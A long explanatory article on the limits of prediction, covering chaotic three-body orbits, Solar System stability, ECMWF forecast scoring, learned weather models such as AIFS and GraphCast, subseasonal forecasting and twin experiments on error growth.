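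Boekholt and colleagues applied the result to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about one parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect quantum mechanics, gravity and relativity all to matter. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. With ε at 10⁻⁵¹, the formula gives just under 5%, so up to 5% of such triples with zero angular momentum would need precision finer than the Planck length to pass the test.

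An error of one Planck length grows to the size of the whole system in about 170 doublings, which multiply it by 1.5 × 10⁵¹. An error of one kilometre takes only 45. Improving the measurement from a kilometre to a Planck length, a factor of more than 10³⁷, therefore makes the forecast less than four times as long. The black holes take about 42,000 years to cross the system, and a typical triple has a Lyapunov time of about one crossing. At that rate, 170 doublings take roughly five million years.

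### Rotation makes it worse

*Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, 2023) compares 12 sets of triples with different amounts of rotation. The share that could magnify a Planck-length error to the size of the system rose from about 5% with no rotation to about 30% in the set with the most. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart had expected triples released from rest to be the most chaotic, because their bodies fall almost straight at one another. But rotation makes the violent encounters that throw a body out less frequent, so the triple survives longer and errors have more time to grow. Among triples that lasted longer than about 20 crossings, the rotating ones also reached higher rates of error growth.

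Gravity works the same way at every size, so the same runs can represent stars or asteroids. The table gives results for the set with the most rotation. The last column replaces the Planck-length error with the pull of one Sun-like star 1,000 parsecs away.

| Three bodies | Size of the system | Doublings from a Planck length | Unpredictable because of a Planck-length error | Unpredictable because of one distant star |
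|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive black holes | 1 parsec | 170 | 30% | 77% |
| Stars | 7 billion kilometres | 158 | 33% | 68% |
| Asteroids | 77,000 kilometres | 142 | 37% | 62% |
| Pebbles | 3.3 metres | 117 | 45% | 57% |
| Dust grains | 1 millimetre | 106 | 49% | 48% |

The share rises to about 50% because smaller systems are fewer doublings away from the Planck length. The bottom rows are only an exercise in scaling, since sunlight and static electricity would push real dust grains far more than their own gravity does.

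### What "fundamentally unpredictable" means

Boekholt and colleagues call these triples "fundamentally unpredictable". The claim is about nature, since Newton's equations are deterministic. If a black hole's position is not defined more finely than a Planck length, starting states that no measurement could tell apart can lead to different outcomes. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) had made a similar argument, from the premise that differences in position smaller than a Planck length have no physical meaning.

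The calculation is weak because it applies Newton's equations at the Planck length, where physicists have no tested theory and no reason to trust those equations. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart acknowledge this. The figures of 5% and 30% are valid for Newton's equations with a smallest length added by hand, but they cannot show that the future of real black holes is undetermined. In 2022, Portegies Zwart and Boekholt argued that three-body chaos magnifies true quantum chance until the motion of stars is random. Their argument assumes that quantum states collapse spontaneously, which is only one of several competing accounts of quantum mechanics.

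The closest approach between two of the black holes averages at least 0.003 parsecs, tens of thousands of times their own size, so relativity matters less at these distances. *Relativistic Pythagorean three-body problem* (Boekholt, Moerman and Portegies Zwart, 2021) added relativistic corrections to Brutus and could still obtain solutions that ran backward to their starting point when it left out the energy lost to gravitational waves. With that loss included, black holes heavier than about ten million Suns merge instead of continuing to orbit, according to the Dutch astronomy site astronomie.nl.

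A practical forecast would be limited by errors far larger than the Planck length. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculate that the distant star in the table shifts the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres. An error of that size grows to a parsec after 50 doublings, and 77% of the triples go through that many within the age of the universe. A forecaster could add the star to the calculation, but the black holes' own galaxy contains billions of others. This limit comes from ordinary gaps in the forecaster's knowledge, so the objection about quantum gravity does not apply to it.

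### Orbits that can still be predicted

Some three-body orbits repeat exactly. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange found five shapes that three bodies can keep while circling their common centre. In three of them the bodies lie in a line, with a different body in the middle each time, and the other two are equilateral triangles that mirror each other. The mathematician Stephen Smale asked, in his list of problems for the twenty-first century, whether the number of such shapes is always finite for larger groups. Tomar (2026), in *Smale's sixth problem for five bodies in the plane*, gave a proof in the proof-checking language Lean that it is finite for five bodies. *Finiteness of planar central configurations of six bodies for all positive masses* (2026), which its two authors prepared with AI assistance, gives the first part of an extension to six.

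In other periodic orbits the bodies weave around one another. Computer searches now find thousands of periodic orbits, as in *Discovery of 10,059 new three-dimensional periodic orbits of general three-body problem* (2025). In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, Kollias and Matzakos (2026) looked for them with neural networks trained to satisfy the equations of motion. But knowing a periodic orbit does little to help predict the motion of three stars picked at random, because periodic orbits need special starting states. If the orbit is unstable, the slightest error also throws the bodies off it, as with the repeating sequences in Lorenz's doubling rule.

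Ordinary starting states can be predictable too. In *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, Trani, Leigh and colleagues (2024) simulated a million encounters between a pair of bodies and a third that fell towards them from 100 times the Earth–Sun distance. The masses were 12.5, 15 and 17.5 Suns. The team varied only two starting angles and mapped the results, colouring each starting point by which body finally escaped. The map had large islands of a single colour, where a small error in the starting angles did not change which body escaped, whereas pure chaos would have mixed the colours everywhere.

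To measure these regions, Trani and colleagues called a starting point regular if more than two-thirds of its 12 nearest neighbours lost the same body. By this test about 37% of the map was regular, and in other set-ups the share ranged from 28% to 84%. Regular triples broke up after a single close encounter, before errors had time to grow much. When the team magnified an apparently chaotic patch, they found thin regular stripes inside it, and more stripes when they magnified it again. As measurements improved, a forecaster could therefore predict some more triples, which fits the slow decline in failures that Boekholt and colleagues found.

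### Statistics of the chaotic orbits

Even when nobody can predict which body will escape, it may still be possible to predict how often each one does. Statistical theories of the three-body problem assume that chaos erases everything about the starting state except the conserved quantities, so the chance of an outcome depends only on how many possible states lead to it. For the encounters in Trani and colleagues' map, one such theory gives the lightest body a 64% chance of escaping, the middle one 25% and the heaviest 11%. In the simulations, the figures were 43%, 30% and 27%.

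The theory was wrong because it didn't account for the many regular orbits. About half of the orbits in which the heaviest body escaped were regular, compared with 22% of those in which the lightest escaped. When Trani and colleagues excluded the regular orbits, the theory largely matched the shapes and sizes of the orbits of the two bodies left behind. This matters for predictions of how often black holes merge, because merging depends strongly on how elongated the pair's orbit is.

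Accurate statistics also take much less computing than accurate individual orbits. Boekholt and colleagues compared the lifetimes of their triples when computed at the lowest and highest accuracy. Individual triples often had quite different lifetimes in the two sets, but a statistical test could not distinguish the sets as a whole.

Some mathematical work supports treating chaotic orbits as random. *Computation of a separatrix map and a normally hyperbolic invariant lamination* (2026) supplies steps towards a proof that certain orbits of asteroids that circle the Sun three times for each orbit of Jupiter behave like a random walk over long periods. All the randomness comes from the choice of initial condition. The proof relies partly on conditions that the mathematicians checked numerically.

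In 1922 Jean Chazy showed that any three-body motion that continues forever belongs to one of seven classes. In one class, called oscillatory, a body makes ever longer excursions but always comes back. Gorodetski and Kaloshin describe it as an open question whether a randomly chosen starting state has a nonzero probability of producing oscillatory motion.

### The Solar System as a slow case

The Solar System is also chaotic. In 1989 the French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that its Lyapunov time is about 5 million years, which means that small errors double about every 3.5 million years. Earth orbits the Sun about five million times in one Lyapunov time, whereas the black holes' Lyapunov time was about one crossing of their system. The Solar System is predictable for many more orbits because the Sun outweighs everything else and the planets stay well apart, so each orbit is nearly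 a two-body ellipse.

At a constant rate of growth, a one-kilometre error in Earth's position would take about 27 doublings, or 94 million years, to grow to the distance between Earth and the Sun. An error of one Planck length would take about 530 million years. The Sun has about 5 billion years left before it becomes a red giant, so by the standard applied to the black holes, the planets' positions by then are fundamentally unpredictable too. Forecasters can be confident that a planet will still be in orbit much further ahead than they can predict its position, so this unpredictability doesn't mean that the planets are likely to collide.

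To estimate the chance of a collision, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations in 2009, each covering 5 billion years and consistent with what astronomers know about the planets. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) reports that in most of them the orbits kept changing gently, as they do now. In 1%, Mercury's orbit became much more eccentric. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts six runs in which Mercury hit the Sun and nine in which it hit Venus. In one run, the orbits of all four inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau repeated that run with tiny changes, and in some repeats Mars or Venus struck Earth.

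The 1% figure for Mercury is well supported. *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008) had already found that Mercury could come close to Venus in about 1% of solutions. The 2021 paper ran 10,560 solutions of a simplified model, and Mercury collided with Venus in 42 of them, or 0.4%. The danger to Earth is less certain. In *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015), Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 runs, and the paper raises the possibility that the earlier collisions came from time steps too long to follow Mercury past the Sun. The runs alone do not settle the question, because if the true chance were 1 in 2,501, a set of 1,600 would contain no case of Earth's orbit becoming unstable about half the time.

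### Neural networks trained on orbits

Brutus is accurate but slow, so researchers tried learned models. In *Newton vs the machine*, Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 9,900 Brutus simulations of three equal masses released from rest in a plane. Given a starting position and a time, the network returns the bodies' positions without calculating the steps in between. It took about a thousandth of a second, which was 100,000 times faster than Brutus on average and 100 million times faster in some cases. Its orbits closely followed the Brutus ones, including some it had not trained on, and it reproduced the way neighbouring orbits separate.

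The best network handled only 3.9 time units, each roughly one crossing of the system, and networks trained on longer periods did worse. At the typical Lyapunov exponent that Breen and colleagues measured, errors double about seven times in that period, compared with 170 times in the black-hole example. Energy should stay constant, but in the network's predictions it was usually off by about 1%, and during close encounters the error could reach ten times the correct value. Adding a correction step reduced typical energy errors to about one part in 100,000.

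Newer models do best at predicting the outcome. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics*, simulated 160,000 triples in which a third body orbits a close pair, all near the border between staying together and breaking up. From the initial conditions, a standard formula classified 62% of cases correctly and a learned model classified 80.5%. Using the early motion helped more. After following about 2,560 of the third body's 10,000 orbits, a learned model rated a random stable triple as more likely to stay together than a random unstable one 98.5% of the time.

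Wan and colleagues also used general-purpose forecasting models to predict how the orbits themselves would change over the next 2,560 circuits. Each model used its previous forecast as the starting point for the next, and errors built up in all of them.

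## The record of real weather forecasts

Each weather forecast can be compared with only one outcome, whereas astronomers can rerun a simulation of three bodies as often as they like. Weather centres make up for this by scoring many forecasts. ECMWF has scores going back to 1980, so it can measure how far ahead it has managed to predict the weather.

### From observations to a starting state

The first guess that ECMWF adjusts is its previous short-range forecast, which meteorologists call the background. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre compares the background with each new observation from a satellite, weather station, aircraft, ship or buoy. A large difference may mean that a sensor has failed or that the forecast was wrong.

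Forecasters then combine the two, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the background temperature is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. If the two errors are unrelated, the best weight for each is one over the square of its error, so the background gets four times the weight of the thermometer. The combined estimate is 10.4 °C, with a typical error of 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than either original error.

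ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once with a method called 4D-Var, which searches for the starting state whose short forecast best fits both the background and several hours of observations. Meteorologists call this state the analysis, and the model steps its equations forward from it.

A single run shows only one possible future, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The model's rules are also inexact, so the runs differ in the uncertain settings that represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid. If half the runs bring rain to Paris, the forecast chance of rain is about 50%. Over many forecasts, the spread of the runs should match the typical error of their average. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports a very good match for large-scale pressure patterns, although on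 the first day the spread is only a moderate guide to where errors will be large.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for large-scale patterns is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is the difference between a value and the long-term average for that place and time of year. Using anomalies stops a forecast from earning credit for putting Norway colder than Spain. If f is the forecast anomaly at each grid point and a is the anomaly that the later analysis shows, then, leaving out a small correction for the average anomaly over the area,

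ACC = Σ f a / √(Σ f² × Σ a²)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one unrelated to the weather scores about 0. ECMWF considers the forecast positions of weather systems useful only when the score is at least 0.6.

A forecast reaches this threshold before it reaches the prediction horizon. If the forecast anomalies are as large as the real ones, the forecast's average squared error is 2(1 − ACC) times that of a guess from long-term averages. The forecast's error is therefore 20% smaller at an ACC of 0.6, and the two errors are equal at 0.5. Below 0.5, the forecast still contains some information, but a forecaster has to shrink the predicted anomalies to benefit from it. Averaging an ensemble does this automatically, because features the runs disagree on cancel out.

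The score of ECMWF's main single forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and the ensemble average's score falls to 0.6 around day 10. In the year to June 2024, the ensemble average did as well at day 9 as an individual ensemble member did at day 7, on a standard measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up.

### Forty years of improvement

Meteorologists often say that forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, meaning that a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Better observations, better methods of combining them, and better models all contributed.

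Recent progress is harder to see in the traditional scores. One of ECMWF's long-running measures is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation of its single forecast drops to 0.8. Haiden and colleagues found no clear recent improvement in it, partly because the weather is easier to predict in some years than in others. To allow for this, they compared current forecasts with ones made by the older, fixed version of the model used to produce ERA5, a consistent reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. By that comparison, ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts of winds, temperatures and pressure patterns above the ground are the best so far.

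Much of the latest gain came from an upgrade in November 2024. According to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, it improved these ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. It also reduced the number of large errors in surface temperature and wind by about 10% in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, but rain forecasts improved by only 0.5 to 1%. Over the past 20 years, the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors, in effect more than 5 °C, has fallen from about 7% to 3%.

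### How learned models forecast

Developers build a learned model by fitting a neural network to decades of reanalysis, adjusting millions of parameters until the network can predict the next atmospheric state from the current one. They do not write equations of motion into it. The best-known examples are GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Aurora from Microsoft, Pangu from Huawei, and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) from ECMWF.

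AIFS takes the present state and the state six hours earlier and predicts the state six hours ahead. According to Boucher (2026), in *ECMWF Updates*, the network was trained first on single six-hour steps, then on forecasts of up to 72 hours in which its own output became the next input. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Another version of AIFS adds random noise inside the network to produce an ensemble of 51 different forecasts.

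Training a network takes a lot of computing, but each forecast afterwards takes little. *Chasing subseasonal forecasts with AI* (Merket, 2026) describes CAMulator, a network that the US National Center for Atmospheric Research trained to imitate its physics-based atmosphere model. CAMulator simulates 480 years of weather in a day, about 350 times as fast as the physics-based model.

The learned models are now more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15% lower for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. For large-scale patterns in single forecasts, Haiden and colleagues report that AIFS and GraphCast are almost equal and lead the physics-based model by about a third of a day, while Pangu is slightly behind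 it.

ECMWF's 2026 slides compare the overall gain to ten years of research and development. The gain of a third of a day equals only three or four years of progress at the historical rate, so the ten-year figure fits rain better than pressure patterns. Some of the lead in single forecasts may also come from blurring. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to smooth out details whose position it cannot predict, which improves the score in the same way as averaging an ensemble.

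AIFS still takes its starting state, called the analysis, from the physics-based system. In May 2026 ECMWF introduced a more accurate analysis and found that it raised the old version's errors in surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF had to train the new version, AIFS v2, on examples of the new analysis to restore the lost skill. The network had evidently fitted peculiarities of the old analysis as well as the behaviour of the atmosphere. ECMWF is also testing a system that avoids this problem by forecasting directly from observations (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

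### Why hurricane winds come out too weak

AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model does, but it underestimates their strength, partly because its grid is coarser. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based model. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre, and a coarse grid spreads them over a wider area.

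Forecasts of storms outside the tropics can show the same fault. In a two-day forecast of Storm Éowyn, which struck Ireland in January 2025, AIFS placed the strongest wind more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based system did. But ECMWF reports that the peak wind in the AIFS forecast was only 33 metres per second, compared with 46 in the physics-based one, although the lowest pressure was similar in both.

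The Jamaica Gleaner's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026) attributes the problem to global training datasets that contain too little detail about storms that change within hours. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo strengthened from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours off Mexico's Pacific coast. A forecast that got such a storm's path right but its strength wrong could leave people on the coast badly prepared, yet the mistake would barely change a score averaged over the globe. Good average scores also don't show whether a learned model magnifies tiny errors as fast as the atmosphere does.

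### Two to six weeks ahead

After about two weeks, most of the information in the starting state is gone, while the influence of the ocean and land surface is still weak. Forecasters call the range from two to six weeks subseasonal, and some call it a "predictability desert". Outside the tropics, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for week 2 are clearly improving, but Haiden and Chevallier describe the trend for weeks 3 and 4 as only marginally significant.

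The limited skill of long-range forecasts comes largely from slow patterns. During El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific stays unusually warm for months, which shifts the odds of rain and heat in distant places. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a region of heavy tropical cloud and rain that travels slowly eastward. Sudden stratospheric warmings disrupt the winds high above the Arctic in winter and can affect the weather below for weeks. Cohen, a climatologist at MIT, also uses autumn snow cover in Siberia and the extent of Arctic sea ice, as MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* describes.

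AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's experimental model for forecasting several weeks ahead, moves forward a day at a time so that errors have fewer steps in which to build up. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that the model matches the physics-based ensemble's skill from week 2 to week 6. Seventeen days before a stratospheric warming in November 2026, 45 of its runs predicted the event. Such events happen only a few times a year, so ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data to test the model on more of them.

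On 29 November the model forecast that most of Europe would be about 1 °C warmer than normal in Christmas week. Snell describes such forecasts as a shift in likelihood. The forecast doesn't give the temperature on Christmas Day, and a cold week would not by itself prove it wrong.

### The AI Weather Quest

Tests on past weather can make a forecasting method look more accurate than it is, because its developers may have adjusted it, even unintentionally, to weather they already knew. The AI Weather Quest, a competition ECMWF launched in August 2025, rules this out by having teams submit their forecasts each week before the weather happens. ECMWF adds up the teams' scores over 13-week seasons. According to ECMWF (2026), 42 teams took part in the first year.

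The teams forecast average temperature and total rainfall over land, and average air pressure at sea level worldwide. Each forecast covers one week, either days 19 to 25 or days 26 to 32. For every cell of a global grid, the organisers divide the past 20 years' values for that time of year into five equally common ranges. The teams then give the probability that the week's value will fall in each range.

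The score compares these probabilities with a forecast of 20% for every range. Let F₁ be the predicted chance of the lowest range, F₂ the chance of the lowest two together, and so on up to F₅, which is always 1. Let Oₖ be 1 if the week turned out to be within the lowest k ranges and 0 if it did not. Then

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + … + (F₅ − O₅)²

skill = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of the 20% forecast

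For the competition, ECMWF adds up the RPS over all places and weeks before dividing. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts no better than long-term averages have a skill of 0.

Useful forecasts can have very low scores. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the chances of five temperature ranges, from coldest to warmest, as 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30%. The warmest range is then 1.5 times as likely as usual, which an energy company would want to know. Yet over many such weeks the skill score averages only about 0.04, because the outcome still depends mostly on chance. Doubling the skill of forecasts this far ahead can therefore be a real achievement even though most of the uncertainty remains.

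### Correcting the odds

*Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning method. It corrects an existing model's probabilities in two ways.

One correction is based on the model's past errors at that place and time of year. If over 20 years the model gave the coldest range an average chance of 30%, and temperatures fell in that range 20% of the time, the method subtracts 10 percentage points. The other correction is a weighted combination of the model's forecast, recent weather at that place and the long-term average, with weights fitted to past results. The method averages the two corrected forecasts. Guan and colleagues retrain it every day, using only data that would have been available when the forecast was made.

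They tested the method on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2016 to 2024. ECMWF already corrects these by comparing each one with the model's past forecasts, so the table shows the improvement over the corrected versions.

| Quantity | Gain in skill, weeks 3 and 4 | Grid cells that improved | Gain for the highest and lowest fifths, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 26–38% | 91–92% | 44–54% |
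| Sea-level pressure | 16–33% | 89–91% | 35–95% |
| Rain and snow | From near zero to clearly positive | 98% | More than 100% |

Guan and colleagues also looked at 543 floods between 2022 and 2024. ECMWF's forecasts of the chance of an unusually wet week around each flood were generally worse than long-term averages, even after ECMWF's own correction. The new method was better than those averages in all three years. When applied to AIFS-SUBS in 2025, it tripled the skill for temperature in week 4 and for rain in week 3.

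For the competition, the team combined corrected ECMWF forecasts with corrected forecasts from PoET, a neural network that adjusts ECMWF's ensemble. From September to November 2025, this entry came first for all three quantities in both weeks, ahead of the physics-based models of six national and international centres, a combination of all six, three versions of AIFS and 34 other teams' systems. For rain, each of the six models did worse than long-term averages, but their combination did better. The winning entry had twice the combination's skill in week 3 and three times its skill in week 4.

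The team won again from December to February, though ECMWF describes the top of the table as close. The two seasons include only 26 weekly forecasts, and the same slow patterns can affect many of them. The nine years of tests on past weather are therefore important support for the result, even though, unlike in a live contest, the outcomes were already known.

### Has anyone broken the two-week limit?

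The press began covering the work on 14 October 2026. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, wrote that it "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, quoted Cohen, one of Guan's co-authors, as saying that Lorenz's "theoretical two-week limit" may have discouraged research on longer forecasts. Cohen never fully believed in the limit, because the atmosphere "likes to fall into these favorite patterns over and over again".

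Some coverage overstated the results. Winn reports that forecasts for two to six weeks ahead beat long-term averages "for the first time", but ECMWF's corrected forecasts had already done so for temperature and pressure. The published tests also stop at day 32, short of six weeks. Winn's statement that the method "doubled forecasting accuracy" refers to skill scores, which start close to zero at this range, so a small gain can double them.

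More importantly, the two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day, while competitors had to forecast the odds for a weekly average. Averaging removes much of the day-to-day variation and leaves the part that changes slowly. Suppose El Niño makes a region 1 °C warmer than usual, while temperatures typically vary by 4 °C from day to day and by 2.5 °C from one weekly average to another. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the chance of being warmer than normal is 60% for a day and 66% for a week. A forecaster can give both figures weeks ahead without predicting individual storms.

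ECMWF's seasonal forecasts for 2025 support this explanation. They had only modest skill, which Haiden and Chevallier attribute to the lack of a strong signal from the tropical Pacific. If forecasters were following individual weather systems for months, the lack of that signal would matter much less.

Lorenz had allowed for statistical forecasts of this kind in 1975. The new method corrects mistakes that the models make repeatedly, so its success shows that forecasters had not been using some of the information in their models. It doesn't measure the starting state more precisely or slow the growth of errors. Cohen may be right that belief in a two-week limit held back research on weekly odds. If so, researchers misread the limit, and correcting their mistake doesn't extend the limit for daily weather.

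### Why climate can be projected for decades

Climate projections predict how changed conditions affect the long-run statistics of weather, which hardly depend on today's weather. In Lorenz's three equations, two runs from almost identical states soon differ in which way the fluid is turning, but over a long time both spend half their time turning each way. Increasing r, the strength of the heating, changes the long-term averages of both runs in the same way. Similarly, extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, and the Earth warms until the outgoing heat balances the incoming sunlight again, whichever storms occur in the meantime. Better measurements of today's weather would do almost nothing to reduce the errors in climate projections, which can arise because modellers don't know future emissions and have to approximate clouds, and because natural variations lasting years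 can hide the trend in one region.

### What forecast scores leave open

Forecast scores put a lower bound on how predictable the weather is. ECMWF's ensemble average scores above 0.6 until about day 10, so large-scale patterns must be predictable at least that far ahead. The scores don't give an upper bound, because a forecast that fails on day 16 may have had a poor starting state, a poor model, or errors too small for any instrument to detect. Even a long period without progress could mean only that forecasters had run out of ideas. AIFS reduced errors by 5 to 15% while using starting states from the physics-based system, so at least some of the earlier error came from the physics-based model and was avoidable. To estimate how much error would remain with almost perfect data and models, researchers need experiments in which they choose the starting error.

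## Model experiments on how far ahead weather could be predicted

In a twin experiment, researchers run one weather model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how fast the two runs separate. One run stands in for the real weather and the other for the forecast. Both use the same equations, so the forecast's equations have no errors, and the researchers know its starting error exactly because they chose it.

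Meteorologists use these experiments to estimate two limits. The practical limit is how far ahead they can forecast with today's data and models, and the intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could forecast if both were almost perfect. To estimate the practical limit, they start the model runs about as far apart as a real analysis is from the truth, and for the intrinsic limit they start them much closer together. In both cases, the runs diverge until they differ as much as two randomly chosen states for that time of year. Because the experiments measure how errors grow in the model, the atmosphere will look more predictable than it is if the model's small errors grow too slowly.

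### The origin of the two-week figure

According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the five-day doubling time behind the two-week figure comes from a 1966 report by the American meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) points out that Lorenz's 1969 paper on eddies of many sizes usually gets the credit instead.

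Modern models give a similar figure even though their errors double in a day or two rather than five days, because the experiments start from much smaller errors.

### Practical and intrinsic limits in numbers

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated both limits with ECMWF's 9-kilometre model. For each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran two sets of ten 20-day forecasts. In one set, the starting states differed by about as much as ECMWF's analysis may differ from the truth. In the other, they differed by a tenth as much, which the team treated as almost perfect knowledge of the starting state.

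With today's errors in the starting state, the runs' mid-latitude winds took 10 to 12 days to differ as much as winds on randomly chosen days. With a tenth of the error, they took 14 to 15 days. By the usual test, an anomaly correlation of 0.6, forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days with today's errors and 13 to 15 days with the reduced errors. Cutting today's errors to a tenth would therefore add three to five days. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 20% improvement would add one day and that halving the error would add two.

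In one of the team's examples, from early January 2016, much of northern Europe was more than 5 °C colder than normal. A run of ECMWF's model started from the analysis 15 days earlier missed this cold spell. When the team changed the starting state by a tenth of today's uncertainty in it, the model simulated northern Europe as slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States as extremely cold.

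To describe how errors grew, the team fitted an equation based on one that Lorenz proposed in 1982:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The term aε is the exponential growth of errors in large weather systems. The constant b is the error that storms and other small-scale processes add even when ε is almost zero. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error nears its maximum. Solving the equation gives the time T in which the error grows from ε₀ to ε:

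T = 1/(a + b) × ln[(aε + b)(1 − ε₀) / ((aε₀ + b)(1 − ε))]

If b is zero, T grows without limit as ε₀ shrinks, as in the ordinary horizon formula. If b is positive, aε₀ + b cannot fall below b, so T cannot exceed a fixed limit, however small ε₀ is.

Round values of a = 0.7 and b = 0.0007 per day roughly reproduce the team's results. If ε starts at 1%, close to today's level, the squared error reaches 95% of its maximum after 10.6 days. Making the starting error ten times smaller, and so its square a hundred times smaller, delays this to 13.9 days. A perfect starting state would add only three more hours. If b were zero, each tenfold reduction in the starting error would add 6.6 days.

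The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Features smaller than 200 kilometres could be predicted less than 3 days ahead, those smaller than 400 kilometres less than 5 days ahead, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres less than 10 days ahead. Lorenz's 1969 calculation had given a limit of only about one day for features of 1,250 kilometres. The two studies agree much better on the largest weather patterns.

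In Penn State's *Predictability limit*, Zhang said that the study "demonstrates conclusively there is a limit", but the paper says only that a limit "may indeed exist". The paper's more careful wording is right, because the runs covered just two short periods and the limit for a perfect starting state comes from the fitted equation. The team checked one pair of runs with a 3-kilometre American model and found that errors grew at much the same rate, but they could run it for only ten days. They also warned that finer models would probably include more fast-growing disturbances, which would make their limit too optimistic. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to Žagar and Szunyogh, who questioned the study's methods and experiments.

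Other twin experiments give somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, summarise work by Judt and by Selz with models fine enough to represent large thunderstorms. Differences between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Above about 50 kilometres, large-scale winds may be predictable for up to 10 to 20 days, according to Eos's summary of a 2025 study by Garny. An extended version of Lorenz's 1965 model, which was far too simple to include storms, gave a limit of about 100 days, according to an Encyclopedia.pub entry.

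### How an error spreads from a storm to the globe

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2007 that very small errors grow in three stages. Selz and Craig (2026) describe these stages in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Growth begins in thunderstorms, where a slight difference in temperature can determine whether warm, moist air starts to rise. As the air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which drives the air up faster. Within 6 to 12 hours, two model runs that began almost alike have their clouds in completely different places.

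The storms then disturb the air around them. Air flows outwards from the cloud tops, and the storms set off gravity waves, in which air rises and falls. Both carry the error away from the storms. The disturbed winds gradually come into balance with the Earth's rotation, so that they blow around areas of high and low pressure instead of straight from high to low.

By then the error is part of the large weather systems and grows along with them. After about two weeks, even the patterns that span the planet differ. Zhang and colleagues saw much of this in their 2019 runs. Near the west coast of the United States, differences between the runs first appeared where rain was falling, then moved with a developing storm. After three days, the runs differed all around the mid-latitudes.

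Errors in today's forecasts are already large enough to grow directly in large weather systems, so their growth in thunderstorms hardly matters. Selz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that growth from small scales takes over only when starting errors fall to about 10% of today's. Until then, each halving of the starting error should extend forecasts by about as much time as the previous halving. The estimate helps to reconcile Lorenz's argument about small eddies with Durran and Gingrich's finding that large-scale errors dominated in the winter storms they studied, because small-scale errors would set the limit only if analyses were more than ten times as accurate as they are now.

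### Learned models and the butterfly effect

A learned model can forecast better than a physics-based one and still misrepresent how tiny errors grow. In a 2023 pilot study, Selz and Craig found that such errors grew far too slowly in Pangu. In their 2026 study, they compared six learned models (Pangu, Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM) with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations and uses a neural network for clouds and other small processes.

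Selz and Craig ran five forecasts with each model from 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. They shrank ECMWF's estimates of the errors in its analysis to 0.1% of their normal size. In ICON's finest version, with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Energy depends on the square of the wind differences, so the differences grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of today's error to roughly a third of it. Growth then slowed, and after two days the energy was doubling about once a day.

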